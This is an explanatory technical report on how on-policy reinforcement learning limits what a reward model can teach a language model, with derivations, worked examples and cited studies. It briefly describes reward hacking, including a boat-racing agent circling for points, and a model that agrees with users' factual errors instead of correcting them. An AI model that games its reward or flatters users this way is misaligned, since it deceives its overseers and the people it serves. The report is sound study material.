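# How on-policy sampling limits what a reward model can teach

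## Reward models, policies and training on the policy's own samples

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that actions with high ratings become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this method late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT in 2022.

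The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it gives each possible response some probability and answers by drawing one response at random according to those probabilities. The reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use a reward model because human preferences are hard to write down, and they have to build it before they train the policy.

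### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in domains where the goal was easy to state, such as winning a game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers goals that are hard to state, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A hand-written reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and simple formulas that roughly capture the intention often produce behavior that satisfies the formula but isn't what the person wanted. Demonstrations are another option, but they are hard to give for a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

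People can recognize good work even when they can't write a rule that identifies it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the whole method to this asymmetry, and Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates it with two chatbots' answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could say which poem they prefer, but few could write a rule that makes the same choice.

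Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which clip was better. An answer took three to five seconds. They then fitted a neural network whose scores predict the answers, using a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two clips, then

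probability that a person picks A over B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A clip that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Fitting adjusts the network until these percentages match people's choices. Only differences in score matter, because adding ten points to every clip's score would leave every prediction unchanged.

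The reward model saves human time. An agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

For a chatbot, two written responses to the same prompt take the place of the clips. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and then about 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, but the training loop is the same.

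### One training step, in order

The training program begins the step by drawing a prompt from a dataset. In the standard setup, the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

The policy then writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A fourth token with a logit of −10 would get a probability of about four in a million. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so in principle the policy can produce any response. But the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and for most possible responses that product is so small that the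 policy will never produce them in practice.

The policy usually writes a group of several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one as a whole.

Next the training program computes an advantage for each response, which is its score minus the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. The program estimates this average from the group. If four responses score 2, 2, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the advantages are −1, −1, −1 and +3. This comparison is necessary because the scores have no natural zero, so a 6 is good only if the policy's responses usually score lower.

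Finally the program changes the policy's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its logits. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero produces no change. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a 2026 set of course slides, summarizes the rule as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff". The expected effect on a response also depends on how probable it already was.

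If all four responses to the same prompt instead score 2, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, apart from the effect of any penalty on its drift. The reward model might have correctly given a fifth response a 6, or even a 60, but the policy did not write that response, so the score was never computed and had no effect on training.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting point

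A reward model is an approximation, so a policy trained to raise its score can end up producing repetitive or degenerate text that the reward model rates highly. To limit this, many training runs add a term that penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. This term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

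The program computes the penalty from the policy's own samples. For each response, it subtracts the log probability under the frozen copy from the log probability under the current policy, multiplies the difference by a constant, β, and subtracts the result from the reward. If the policy now gives a response a 10% chance and the frozen copy gives it 1%, the difference is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. Lambert's *Lecture 10* reports that the open-source training library open-instruct currently sets β to 0.05, which makes the penalty for this response about 0.12 points.

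The penalty also changes which policy is optimal. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(r/β). A response that the base model would almost never write can therefore stay rare even at the optimum, unless its reward is large relative to β. This would hold even if the policy could try every response. The limit from sampling is separate and applies even without a penalty.

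This matters because some kinds of training are phasing out the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, calls it critical when a learned reward model supplies the score, while training on automatically checkable answers often reduces or drops it. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models from 2026 trained to work as agents, don't use the penalty.

### What REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO have in common

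Three algorithms recur in this literature. The simplest, REINFORCE, weights each sampled response by its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an additional model to predict the expected score at each token and computes advantages against that prediction. It also limits the size of each update by tracking the ratio between a token's probability under the new weights and its probability under the weights that produced the sample. Once that ratio has moved in the intended direction past a set margin, such as 20%, the token stops contributing to the update.

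DeepSeek developed GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which is popular for training models to reason. It keeps PPO's cap but doesn't need the additional model, because it uses the group's average score as the baseline. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would turn the −1, −1, −1 and +3 above into roughly −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and +1.7.

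Lambert describes the three methods as differing mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they restrain the update. In all three, the current policy generates responses, and the update adjusts their probabilities according to how well they did. None of them has the reward model score responses from another source. A better advantage estimate makes the update less noisy, and a good cap makes it more stable, but neither adds responses to the batch.

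### On-policy and off-policy

This kind of training is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from samples it has just produced. Off-policy training uses responses from any other source, such as a stronger model, a human writer or a much earlier version of the same policy.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares on-policy reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach. The feedback is about the player's own moves, but it arrives only once per game and does not identify the move that lost. Off-policy learning is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a beginner will rarely reach.

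Thinking Machines uses the comparison to explain why a beginner who only imitates a grandmaster is helpless after a mistake the grandmaster would never make. The comparison also shows the limits of learning only from feedback on one's own moves. A perfect judge who comments on every move the beginner plays, and on no others, can correct bad habits and confirm good ones. But if the beginner never thinks to play a winning queen sacrifice, the judge won't mention it, however well the judge understands the position.

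The boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is a little blurred in practice. In Stanford's strict version, every gradient step needs new samples. PPO and GRPO usually take one to four steps on each batch, so by the last step the policy has moved slightly away from the one that wrote the responses. They correct for this with importance sampling, which reweights each token by the same probability ratio that the cap applies to. Yang and colleagues still class both algorithms as on-policy, since the correction covers a small drift within one round rather than behavior from a different policy. Both algorithms then discard the batch, which *Buffer Matters* (2026) calls the "use-once-and-discard" principle and finds throughout the GRPO family.

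On-policy training discards data that cost money to produce, but Yang and colleagues point out that a language model can generate new responses cheaply compared with a robot that has to act in the world, and that fresh samples avoid the instability of learning from another policy's samples. They describe current practice as "overwhelmingly on-policy". Off-policy methods exist for language models, including some that replay old successes or mix in a stronger model's solutions, but they remain the exception.

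### Two ways a behavior goes unvisited

A policy can fail to produce some behavior during training either because the situation for it rarely arises or because the policy rarely makes the choices that lead to it. The probability of a complete episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied by the probability of each choice the policy makes and, if an outside environment responds, the probability of each response. If any one of these is close to zero, so is the probability of the episode.

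In one case, the situation never comes up in training. If the training prompts for a customer-service assistant happen to include no customer who threatens self-harm, the policy gets no feedback on how to respond to one. This gap comes from the prompts rather than from on-policy sampling. Developers can fix it by adding such prompts, if they think of it, because the policy will then write responses to them and the reward model will score them.

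In the other case, the situation comes up constantly but the policy never responds in the relevant way. Suppose thousands of prompts contain a user's confident factual error, and the policy agrees every time. A polite correction would score far higher, but the policy's probability of producing one is one in ten million. Ten thousand more such prompts would barely help, since the policy would very probably agree with the user each time.

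The two cases can look alike with agents, which take many actions in a row. An agent that never opens a certain log file will never read an alarming entry in it. The agent's own choices prevented that situation, though it may seem that it just didn't come up. If we count the whole sequence of actions as a single response, as is convenient here, this belongs with the user's uncorrected error, because the starting task was available and the policy gave almost no probability to the sequence that would have led to the file.

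Prompts missing from the training data are a real problem for developers, but a familiar one, like gaps in any other dataset. The sections below deal mainly with good responses that the policy hardly ever gives to prompts that do appear in training.

### Assuming that the reward model is right

Real reward models make mistakes, and much of the literature on this kind of training is about policies that exploit those mistakes. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items and circled one small area to collect the same ones repeatedly, without finishing the race. A reward model is also likely to be least accurate on unfamiliar behavior. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, people compared clips of the policy's own attempts, so a score for behavior quite unlike those attempts would have been an extrapolation.

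Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this report assumes that the reward model scores every response as its designers would, including responses nobody has ever produced. No such model exists, but assuming one rules out wrong scores, the usual explanation when a policy fails to learn. It also means that a better reward model could not fix the failures that remain. Improving the scores of responses that the policy never writes does not affect training, because training never uses those scores.

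The remaining question is which of an accurate reward model's possible judgments reach the policy through the training loop.

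## How an update weights each response by its probability

The goal of training is to raise the average reward of the policy's responses. Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y and r(y) for the score that the reward model would give it. The average reward, J, is a sum over every possible response:

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

No program can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score all of them. The standard derivation replaces the sum with a quantity that a program can estimate from a few responses. This step also brings each response's probability into the update.

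### Deriving the update

The program needs the gradient of J, written ∇J. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the slope of the average reward as that weight increases. Changing the policy's weights changes the probabilities but not the scores, so the gradient acts only on p:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

This still runs over every response. The next step, the log-derivative trick, uses a fact from calculus: the gradient of log p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). It follows that ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), and therefore

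∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

The extra factor p(y) turns the sum into an average over the policy's responses, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. Random sampling from the policy approximates this average because it draws likelier responses more often. So the program samples a few responses and, for each one, finds the direction to move the model's weights that would make it more likely. It then multiplies each direction by the response's score and averages the results.

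Lambert gives the same derivation for an agent that takes many actions in an environment. The probabilities of the starting situation and of the environment's reactions don't depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving only the terms for the policy's actions.

Subtracting the same number from every score does not change ∇J, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the average reward J gives the advantage, A(y) = r(y) − J, and makes the estimate of ∇J less noisy.

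### What the policy receives from the reward model

In this formula, r(y) is a number that scales the update direction for response y. The update doesn't differentiate r(y), so an automatic check can replace the reward model. A learned reward model is a neural network, so its gradients might indicate how to improve a response, but the standard algorithms don't use them.

An update therefore uses only the scores of the responses the policy sampled, although the reward function assigns a score to every possible response. If two reward functions agree on every response in a batch, they produce the same update, however much they disagree elsewhere.

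Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers usually judge a reward model on a benchmark of response pairs from many sources, but training applies it only to the training prompts and to responses sampled from the current policy. If those responses differ much from the ones in the benchmark, the benchmark result can be misleading.

### The push on a single logit

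Suppose each possible response y has its own logit, z(y), and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. This simplified setup shows how strongly the formula acts on a single response, although a real language model has logits for tokens rather than whole responses.

The slope of log p for the response the policy drew is 1 − p with respect to that response's own logit. With respect to any other response's logit, the slope is −p, where p is the other response's probability. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, writes out the resulting update for one draw with advantage A and learning rate η (the step size):

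change in the drawn response's logit = η × (1 − p) × A

change in any other response's logit = −η × p × A

In each line, p is the probability of the response whose logit changes. The changes add up to zero, so an update raises some logits and lowers others by the same total. Both lines use only the reward of the drawn response.

Now average over everything the policy might draw. With probability p(y) it draws y, and y's logit moves by (1 − p(y)) A(y). When it draws some other response y′ instead, y's logit moves by −p(y) A(y′). Adding these up, each weighted by how often it happens, gives

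p(y) A(y) − p(y) Σ p(y′) A(y′)

The last sum is the policy's average advantage, which is zero by definition, since advantages measure distance from the average. What remains, per unit of learning rate, is

expected push on z(y) = p(y) × A(y)

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, a study of game-playing agents. A response's reward affects that response's logit only after being multiplied by the probability the policy already gives the response.

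Suppose the policy almost always agrees with a user's factual error and politely corrects it one time in ten million. If agreement scores 0 and the correction scores 1, the expected push on the correction is one ten-millionth. A response with a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.01 gets a push of 0.005. The correction would need an advantage of 50,000 to get the same push.

Any particular long response is improbable. If every token in a 500-token answer had a 90% chance, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^−23. Reinforcement learning still changes how models write long answers, so a small p(y) does not prevent learning on its own. A response shares its logits and weights with many similar ones, and an update from sampling any of them changes the probability of all of them. "Response" in these calculations is therefore best read as a kind of response, such as "corrects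 the user's error", with the probabilities of all its wordings added together. The limit applies to kinds of response that are improbable in total.

### Expected push and actual sample

The expected push describes an average over endless draws. In an actual batch, a response is either present or absent.

When the policy draws a rare response, the response's logit moves by η × (1 − p) × A, which is almost η × A because p is close to zero. Li notes that a rarely chosen action gets a proportionally bigger correction than a common one. The expected update is still tiny because the policy almost never draws the response. In batches without it, its logit moves slightly, by −η × p × A for each response the policy did draw, where A is the drawn response's advantage. This movement would be the same whether the missing response were the best or the worst possible answer, because its reward doesn't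 affect the update.

Softmax also changes the probabilities of responses that the policy didn't sample. Probabilities must add up to one, so when the logit of one response rises while the others stay fixed, every other response loses the same percentage of its probability, whether it is excellent or harmful.

*Experience is the Best Teacher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equations to a language model's individual tokens. A good sample raises the logits of the tokens it contains and lowers the logits of all the alternatives at each position. A bad sample does the reverse, raising the logits of many untried tokens. Very few of the possible tokens at a given position are desirable, so when most samples are bad, the updates mainly raise the logits of irrelevant tokens. After a bad sample, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. Punishing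 a wrong answer therefore strengthens the policy's other common answers far more than it strengthens a correct answer that the policy rarely produces.

### Situations that the policy avoids

When an agent takes many actions in a row, one more factor enters the push. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyze policies that choose actions in a series of states, meaning the situations that the agent can be in. Up to a constant,

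expected push on an action in a state = share of time spent in the state × probability of the action there × advantage of the action there

Suppose that in one run out of 1,000, the agent opens a log file containing an alarming entry, and that it reports the entry half the time after reading it. Reporting scores 1 and ignoring the entry scores 0, so reporting has an advantage of 0.5. The push toward reporting is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00025. The push would be a thousand times stronger if the agent opened the file in every run, and zero if it never did, even though the agent would still ignore the entry half the time if it opened the file.

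In the extreme case Agarwal and colleagues describe, only a few states carry a reward and the policy reaches none of them, so its gradient is exactly zero even though it may be the worst possible policy. They also show that in a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, a large share of policies have almost no gradient even though they choose every action with a reasonable probability. For example, a policy that makes the right choice half the time at each of 30 steps completes the chain about once in a billion attempts.

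Their convergence guarantees depend on what they call the distribution mismatch coefficient. This is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often an optimal policy would be in a state to how often training starts there. If an optimal policy spends much of its time in states far from where training starts, the coefficient is large and the guarantee is weak. They prove that methods using only the plain gradient can't avoid such a dependence, even with exact gradients.

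The same applies within a single answer, where each token's state is the text before it. If the policy rarely writes the first sentence of an excellent argument, updates barely raise the probability of the token that would complete it. Zabounidis and colleagues write that updates carry "no direct signal" for unvisited states. Training can still change the policy's behavior in those states, but only through weights that the policy also uses in visited states.

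### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One is good, one is poor and one is destructive. The policy almost never produces the destructive one.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected first push | Probability when the good response reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.21 | 0.99 |
| Poor | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.01 |
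| Destructive | 0.000001 | −1 | −1.7 | −0.0000017 | 0.00000022 |

The average reward at the start is 0.7, to within about one part in a million. The destructive response has by far the worst advantage, but the push against it is more than 100,000 times weaker than the push against the poor response.

If training continues with exact gradients and small steps until the good response has a probability of 99%, the good response's logit rises by about 1.87 and the poor response's logit falls by the same amount. The destructive response's probability falls from one in a million to about 2.2 × 10^−7, though its own logit hardly moves. The probability falls because the good response's logit rises, which cuts the ratio of the destructive response's probability to the good response's to 15% of its starting value. The good response's probability also grows by a factor of 1.41, so the destructive response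 ends with about 0.15 × 1.41 ≈ 0.22 of its original probability.

The destructive response's reward had almost no effect on this. If its reward had been +1, the same as the good response's, the first push on it would have been upward, at +0.0000003. Its probability would still have fallen to 2.2 × 10^−7, differing from the actual result by less than one part in 10,000.

Even an enormous reward has little more effect. Changing the destructive response's reward from −1 to −1000 lowers its final probability by about 3%, to 2.1 × 10^−7. About two-thirds of this extra drop comes from the push on its own logit. The rest comes from the other two responses, whose advantages rise because the lower reward slightly reduces the average. A reward of +1000 would make the destructive response by far the best one, but its final probability would be only about 3% higher than with a reward of −1, and training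 would still have cut it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

All of this assumes exact gradients, which include every response in proportion to its probability. Real training uses samples. If the policy's chance of giving the destructive response stayed at one in a million, 100,000 draws would miss it about 90% of the time. In practice the chance of missing it is higher, because its probability falls as training proceeds. Whenever the draws miss it, its reward has no effect, so two training runs with the same random seed would end with identical weights even if one gave the destructive response a reward of −1 and the other −1000.

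The outcome of the example depends on when training stops. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient steps on a softmax policy with a separate logit for each action eventually reach the best policy, though they give no bound on how long this takes. In the example with a reward of +1000, the neglected response's probability would first drop to about three in 100 million, then recover very slowly. The response would overtake the good one after several hundred times as much training as the good response needed to reach 99%. With training on samples, this recovery could not begin until the policy drew the neglected response.

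### Two reward functions that train nearly the same policy

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of what happens in the example for linear softmax policies. In these policies, each response has a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, and its logit is a weighted sum of those numbers.

Their first proposition gives the rate at which a response's logit changes during training. The response itself contributes its probability times its advantage times the squared length of its feature vector. Every other response contributes its own probability times its own advantage times the dot product of the two feature vectors. If the feature vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the contributions from other responses vanish and the rate is p × A, as in the three-response example.

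Their second proposition compares two reward functions that give the same score to every response outside some set of improbable ones, but may disagree in any way within that set. If two copies of the same policy are trained, one on each reward function, and the starting probability of the whole set is small enough, the two policies stay close throughout a fixed period of training. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any collection of responses.

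"Small enough" has an exact meaning. To keep the distance below ε up to time T, the set's starting probability must be at most

2ε / (Δ × exp(10 B² T))

where Δ is the largest disagreement between the two reward functions, B is the length of the longest feature vector, and T is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate.

The proof has three parts. First, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the logits change at a bounded rate and the set's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(4B²T). Second, the gradient multiplies any disagreement between the reward functions by the set's probability, so the two runs receive nearly the same update at any moment. Third, any small gap that opens between the runs can grow by a further factor of at most exp(6B²T). The coefficients 4 and 6 add up to the 10 in the formula.

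Shang and colleagues prove that improbable responses have a negligible effect on updates even with exact gradients, which include every response in every update. The softmax function alone accounts for this, so rare sampling is not the only reason these responses matter little.

Shang and colleagues classify a reward model's wrong scores on improbable responses as "benign" errors. A mistakenly high score does little harm if the policy has almost no chance of writing that response. The two reward functions play symmetrical roles in the theorem, so it applies equally to correct scores. If all of an accurate reward model's scores on improbable responses are replaced with zeros, training will produce nearly the same policy, so the correct scores had contributed almost nothing.

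Shang and colleagues note that the setting is simpler than real training because it uses a linear softmax policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. With many prompts and a neural network, what the policy learns on one prompt can change its behavior on another.

The time limit is a more serious restriction, because the threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. If all feature vectors have length one, the reward functions disagree by the maximum of 2, and the two policies may differ by at most one percentage point, then the set's starting probability must be below about 4.5 × 10^−7 for one unit of training time and about 2 × 10^−11 for two. The three-response example takes about 52 units to bring the good response to 99%, and for that long the theorem would require a starting probability of about 10^−229. By direct calculation, a response starting at one in a million has negligible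 influence over the same period, so the theorem's bound is far stricter than this example needs. The theorem guarantees the result only for short training or extremely improbable responses, and how far the result holds beyond that depends on the run.

Shang and colleagues also tried using this idea to evaluate reward models. They trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each and checked which measure of a reward model's quality best predicted the improvement. One measure gave more weight to responses that were probable under the policy being trained. This weighting didn't consistently help, and they conclude that scores on improbable responses are probably not a main reason why ordinary accuracy predicts improvement so poorly. But the test was mild because, to avoid favoring short responses, they used each response's average probability per token, which greatly shrinks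 the differences. A 100-token response whose tokens each have a 50% chance is 2^100 times as probable as one whose tokens each have a 25% chance, but its average is only twice as high.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

The probability weighting can also slow training even when the policy produces the right responses. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is the squared advantage averaged over the policy's own responses. In the three-response example, it is about 0.21 at the start, and the destructive response accounts for about 0.000003 of that.

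"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that training is slow when the variance of the reward across the policy's responses is small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of one over the cube root of that variance. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, because its scores for the probable responses are nearly equal. Training can be much faster with another reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

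"Perfectly accurate" in their theorem means only that the reward model ranks responses correctly. The accurate reward model assumed here also gives the scores its designers would give, and they could respond to this problem by spreading the scores further apart. This helps only when the policy produces responses of noticeably different quality. If all of its probable responses deserve the same score, an accurate reward model must score them equally, and nothing in the update favors a better response that the policy doesn't write.

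### The KL-penalized optimum uses every reward

The picture changes if we ask where training should end up instead of how it moves. With the KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

where p₀ is the base model's probability. The optimal policy described earlier follows from this objective, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. So the slope of the objective with respect to p(y), which is r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β, must have the same value for every response. Solving for p(y) gives

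p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov found solutions of this form in control theory in 2005 and 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered them.

This formula includes every response's reward, whether or not the policy would ever write that response, and rare responses can matter a great deal. With the same three starting probabilities as before and a β of 0.05, the value in open-instruct, the optimal policy gives the destructive response a probability of about 6 × 10^−24 if its reward is −1. If its reward is +1, equal to the good response's, the probability is about 1.4 in a million. If its reward is +2, the probability is 99.9%. It becomes the most probable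 response once its reward exceeds about 1.67.

No reward can raise a base probability of exactly zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers a base model that gives successful answers zero probability. Any policy that gave them a nonzero probability would incur an infinite penalty, so the best policy is the base model itself. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so this is a limiting case for language models.

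The optimum is a property of the objective, and ordinary training approaches it by the same probability-weighted steps as before. The expected push on a logit under the KL penalty is

p(y) × (advantage of y, computed from rewards minus penalties)

At the start, the policy equals the base model, so the penalty is zero and the first pushes are those in the table. With a reward of +2 for the third response, the optimal policy would write it almost every time, but the first push toward it is +0.0000013, about 160,000 times weaker than the push toward the good response.

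Some training runs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, but the update still weights each response by its probability. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives the gradient for this objective, and Zabounidis and colleagues reach the same form for logits. With a bonus weight of 0.05, a response with a one-in-a-million probability gains about 0.7 in effective reward, since the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. The update then multiplies that gain by one in a million.

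The factor p(y) comes from the plain gradient, and other update rules can remove it. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each response, this rescaling cancels p(y) exactly, so each logit moves in proportion to its response's advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with exact gradients this method converges quickly, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of possible actions or the distribution mismatch. In the three-response example with a reward of +2 for the neglected response, the neglected response would overtake the good one after a total step size of about 13.5. After a total of 20, the policy would match the KL-penalized optimum for β = 0.05, because the natural gradient passes through these optima as β shrinks.

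This works only if the program has an advantage value for every response. To get the right push on average, a program that learns advantages from samples would have to multiply the rare response's advantage by a million on the one draw in a million that produces it, and use zero on all the others.

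## How often a good response must succeed before training picks it up

In many training tasks the reward is either 1 or 0, as when code passes or fails its tests. If the responses in a group all fail or all succeed, their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability q on each attempt. A group of N attempts contains at least one success with probability

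1 − (1 − q)^N

With groups of eight responses, a policy that succeeds one time in ten gets at least one success in 57% of its groups. At one in 100, the share is 7.7%. At one in 10,000, it is 0.08%, so it would take about 1,250 groups, on average, to get one that the policy can learn from.

Each successful group raises the probability q a little, which brings the next success sooner. A run that gets a few successes early can therefore speed up, while another run with the same settings may use its whole budget on groups that fail.

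A learned reward model gives graded scores, so a group of eight failures rarely all get the same score, and training on them moves the policy toward the better ones. This helps only if the better failures resemble a good response. A model that always accepts a user's factual error might learn to accept it more briefly or more politely. An accurate reward model would give both changes higher scores, but neither would bring the model closer to correcting the error.

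### The coverage coefficient

If the base model hardly ever writes a good response, any training method has to draw many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a minimum number. They count the scores an algorithm requests separately from the responses it samples. Scores are often scarcer, because they may come from people or slow checks.

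Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient. It compares the base model's probabilities, p₀, with those of the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, p*:

C = the largest value of p*(y) / p₀(y), over all prompts and responses

The coefficient C is roughly the number of responses one would have to draw from the base model to get a high-reward response by chance. In the three-response example from the previous section, with β = 0.05, suppose the neglected response has a reward of +2. The base model writes it one time in a million and the optimal policy writes it 99.9% of the time, so C is about a million. If the neglected response has a reward of −1 instead, the optimal policy nearly always writes the good response, which the base model already writes 70% of the time, so C is about 1.4.

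The lower bound applies to any algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal policy whenever the coverage coefficient is at most C. With rewards scaled so that the largest difference between two responses is 1, the algorithm must do one of two things. It can request scores for at least an eighth as many responses as exist, which is hopeless for responses of any length. Otherwise the number of samples it draws must be at least a constant times the smallest of

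C, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2)

where d is the length of each response's feature vector. When d is at least 1/β³, the last term is never the smallest. The middle term limits how much the theorem can prove. At β = 0.05 it is about 22,000, so the theorem can't establish a requirement much beyond that, however poor the coverage.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The algorithm may choose any weights and sample from the resulting policy, which is more freedom than ordinary training has. But a policy will rarely produce the hidden response unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The algorithm can instead draw about C responses from the base model to find it.

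Active exploration, in which the algorithm deliberately selects informative responses, can reduce the number of scores needed but not the number of samples. Ordinary training scores every response the policy writes, so poor coverage raises both numbers. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses from the base model and obtains scores only for prompt-response pairs that differ in ways the scored pairs don't yet cover. The number of scores it needs does not depend on C, but the number of samples still grows with C. The trained policy also needs extra samples when it is used, because it draws up to about C responses from the base model to produce each response and rejects most of them.

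This is a worst-case result for linear softmax policies. The proof uses a case where the frequent responses provide no useful information about the hidden one. In a neural network, they often provide some because the same weights produce both.

A single badly covered response can also make the coefficient enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use an average instead. They draw responses from a policy that does the task well and measure what share of them are at least N times less likely under the model than under that policy. If the share is 5% for N = 1,000, then taking the best of roughly 1,000 responses from the model falls short of the good policy by on the order of five percentage points. They prove this for choosing the best of many responses. For training with GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

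Their experiments also show that average fit to the data, the usual measure of a base model, can be misleading. On a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during pretraining while average fit kept improving. For large N, coverage better predicted whether any of N attempts would succeed.

### A graph search that the base model never solved

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which the base model's success rate was effectively zero. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and star-shaped graphs with several branches running out from a center node. The prompt lists the connections and names the center and the end of one branch, and the model has to write the path between them. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never wrote a correct path, so every group scored zero. They call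 this the zero-reward barrier.

The experiments used four training methods. The simplest was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. VinePPO gives credit to individual steps of a response by generating continuations from before and after each step and comparing how often they succeed. Progress Rewards does the same with continuations from a different policy. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the policy for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage more varied attempts.

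All four methods stayed at zero, including VinePPO and Progress Rewards, which ran about five times as long as the others. VinePPO's step-by-step credit didn't help, because every step is valued at zero if no continuation succeeds.

For Progress Rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh also supplied continuations from helper models that could solve the hard graphs 65% or 85% of the time. About half or more of the steps then received some credit, but the policy still failed and often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helper models behaved too differently from the policy. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also failed. When nearly every attempt fails, it gives failures very large negative weights, which pushed the policy into repetition.

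The methods worked when the base model could already solve the task some of the time. All four learned the task on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time.

Changing the training data was more effective. Prakash and Buvanesh kept Dr. GRPO as it was and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportion:

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | Hard graphs afterward | What the policy learned |
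|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Solved | To search the branches |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not solved | To explore two branches and then answer |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not solved | To look up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Solved | To solve every kind in the mixture |

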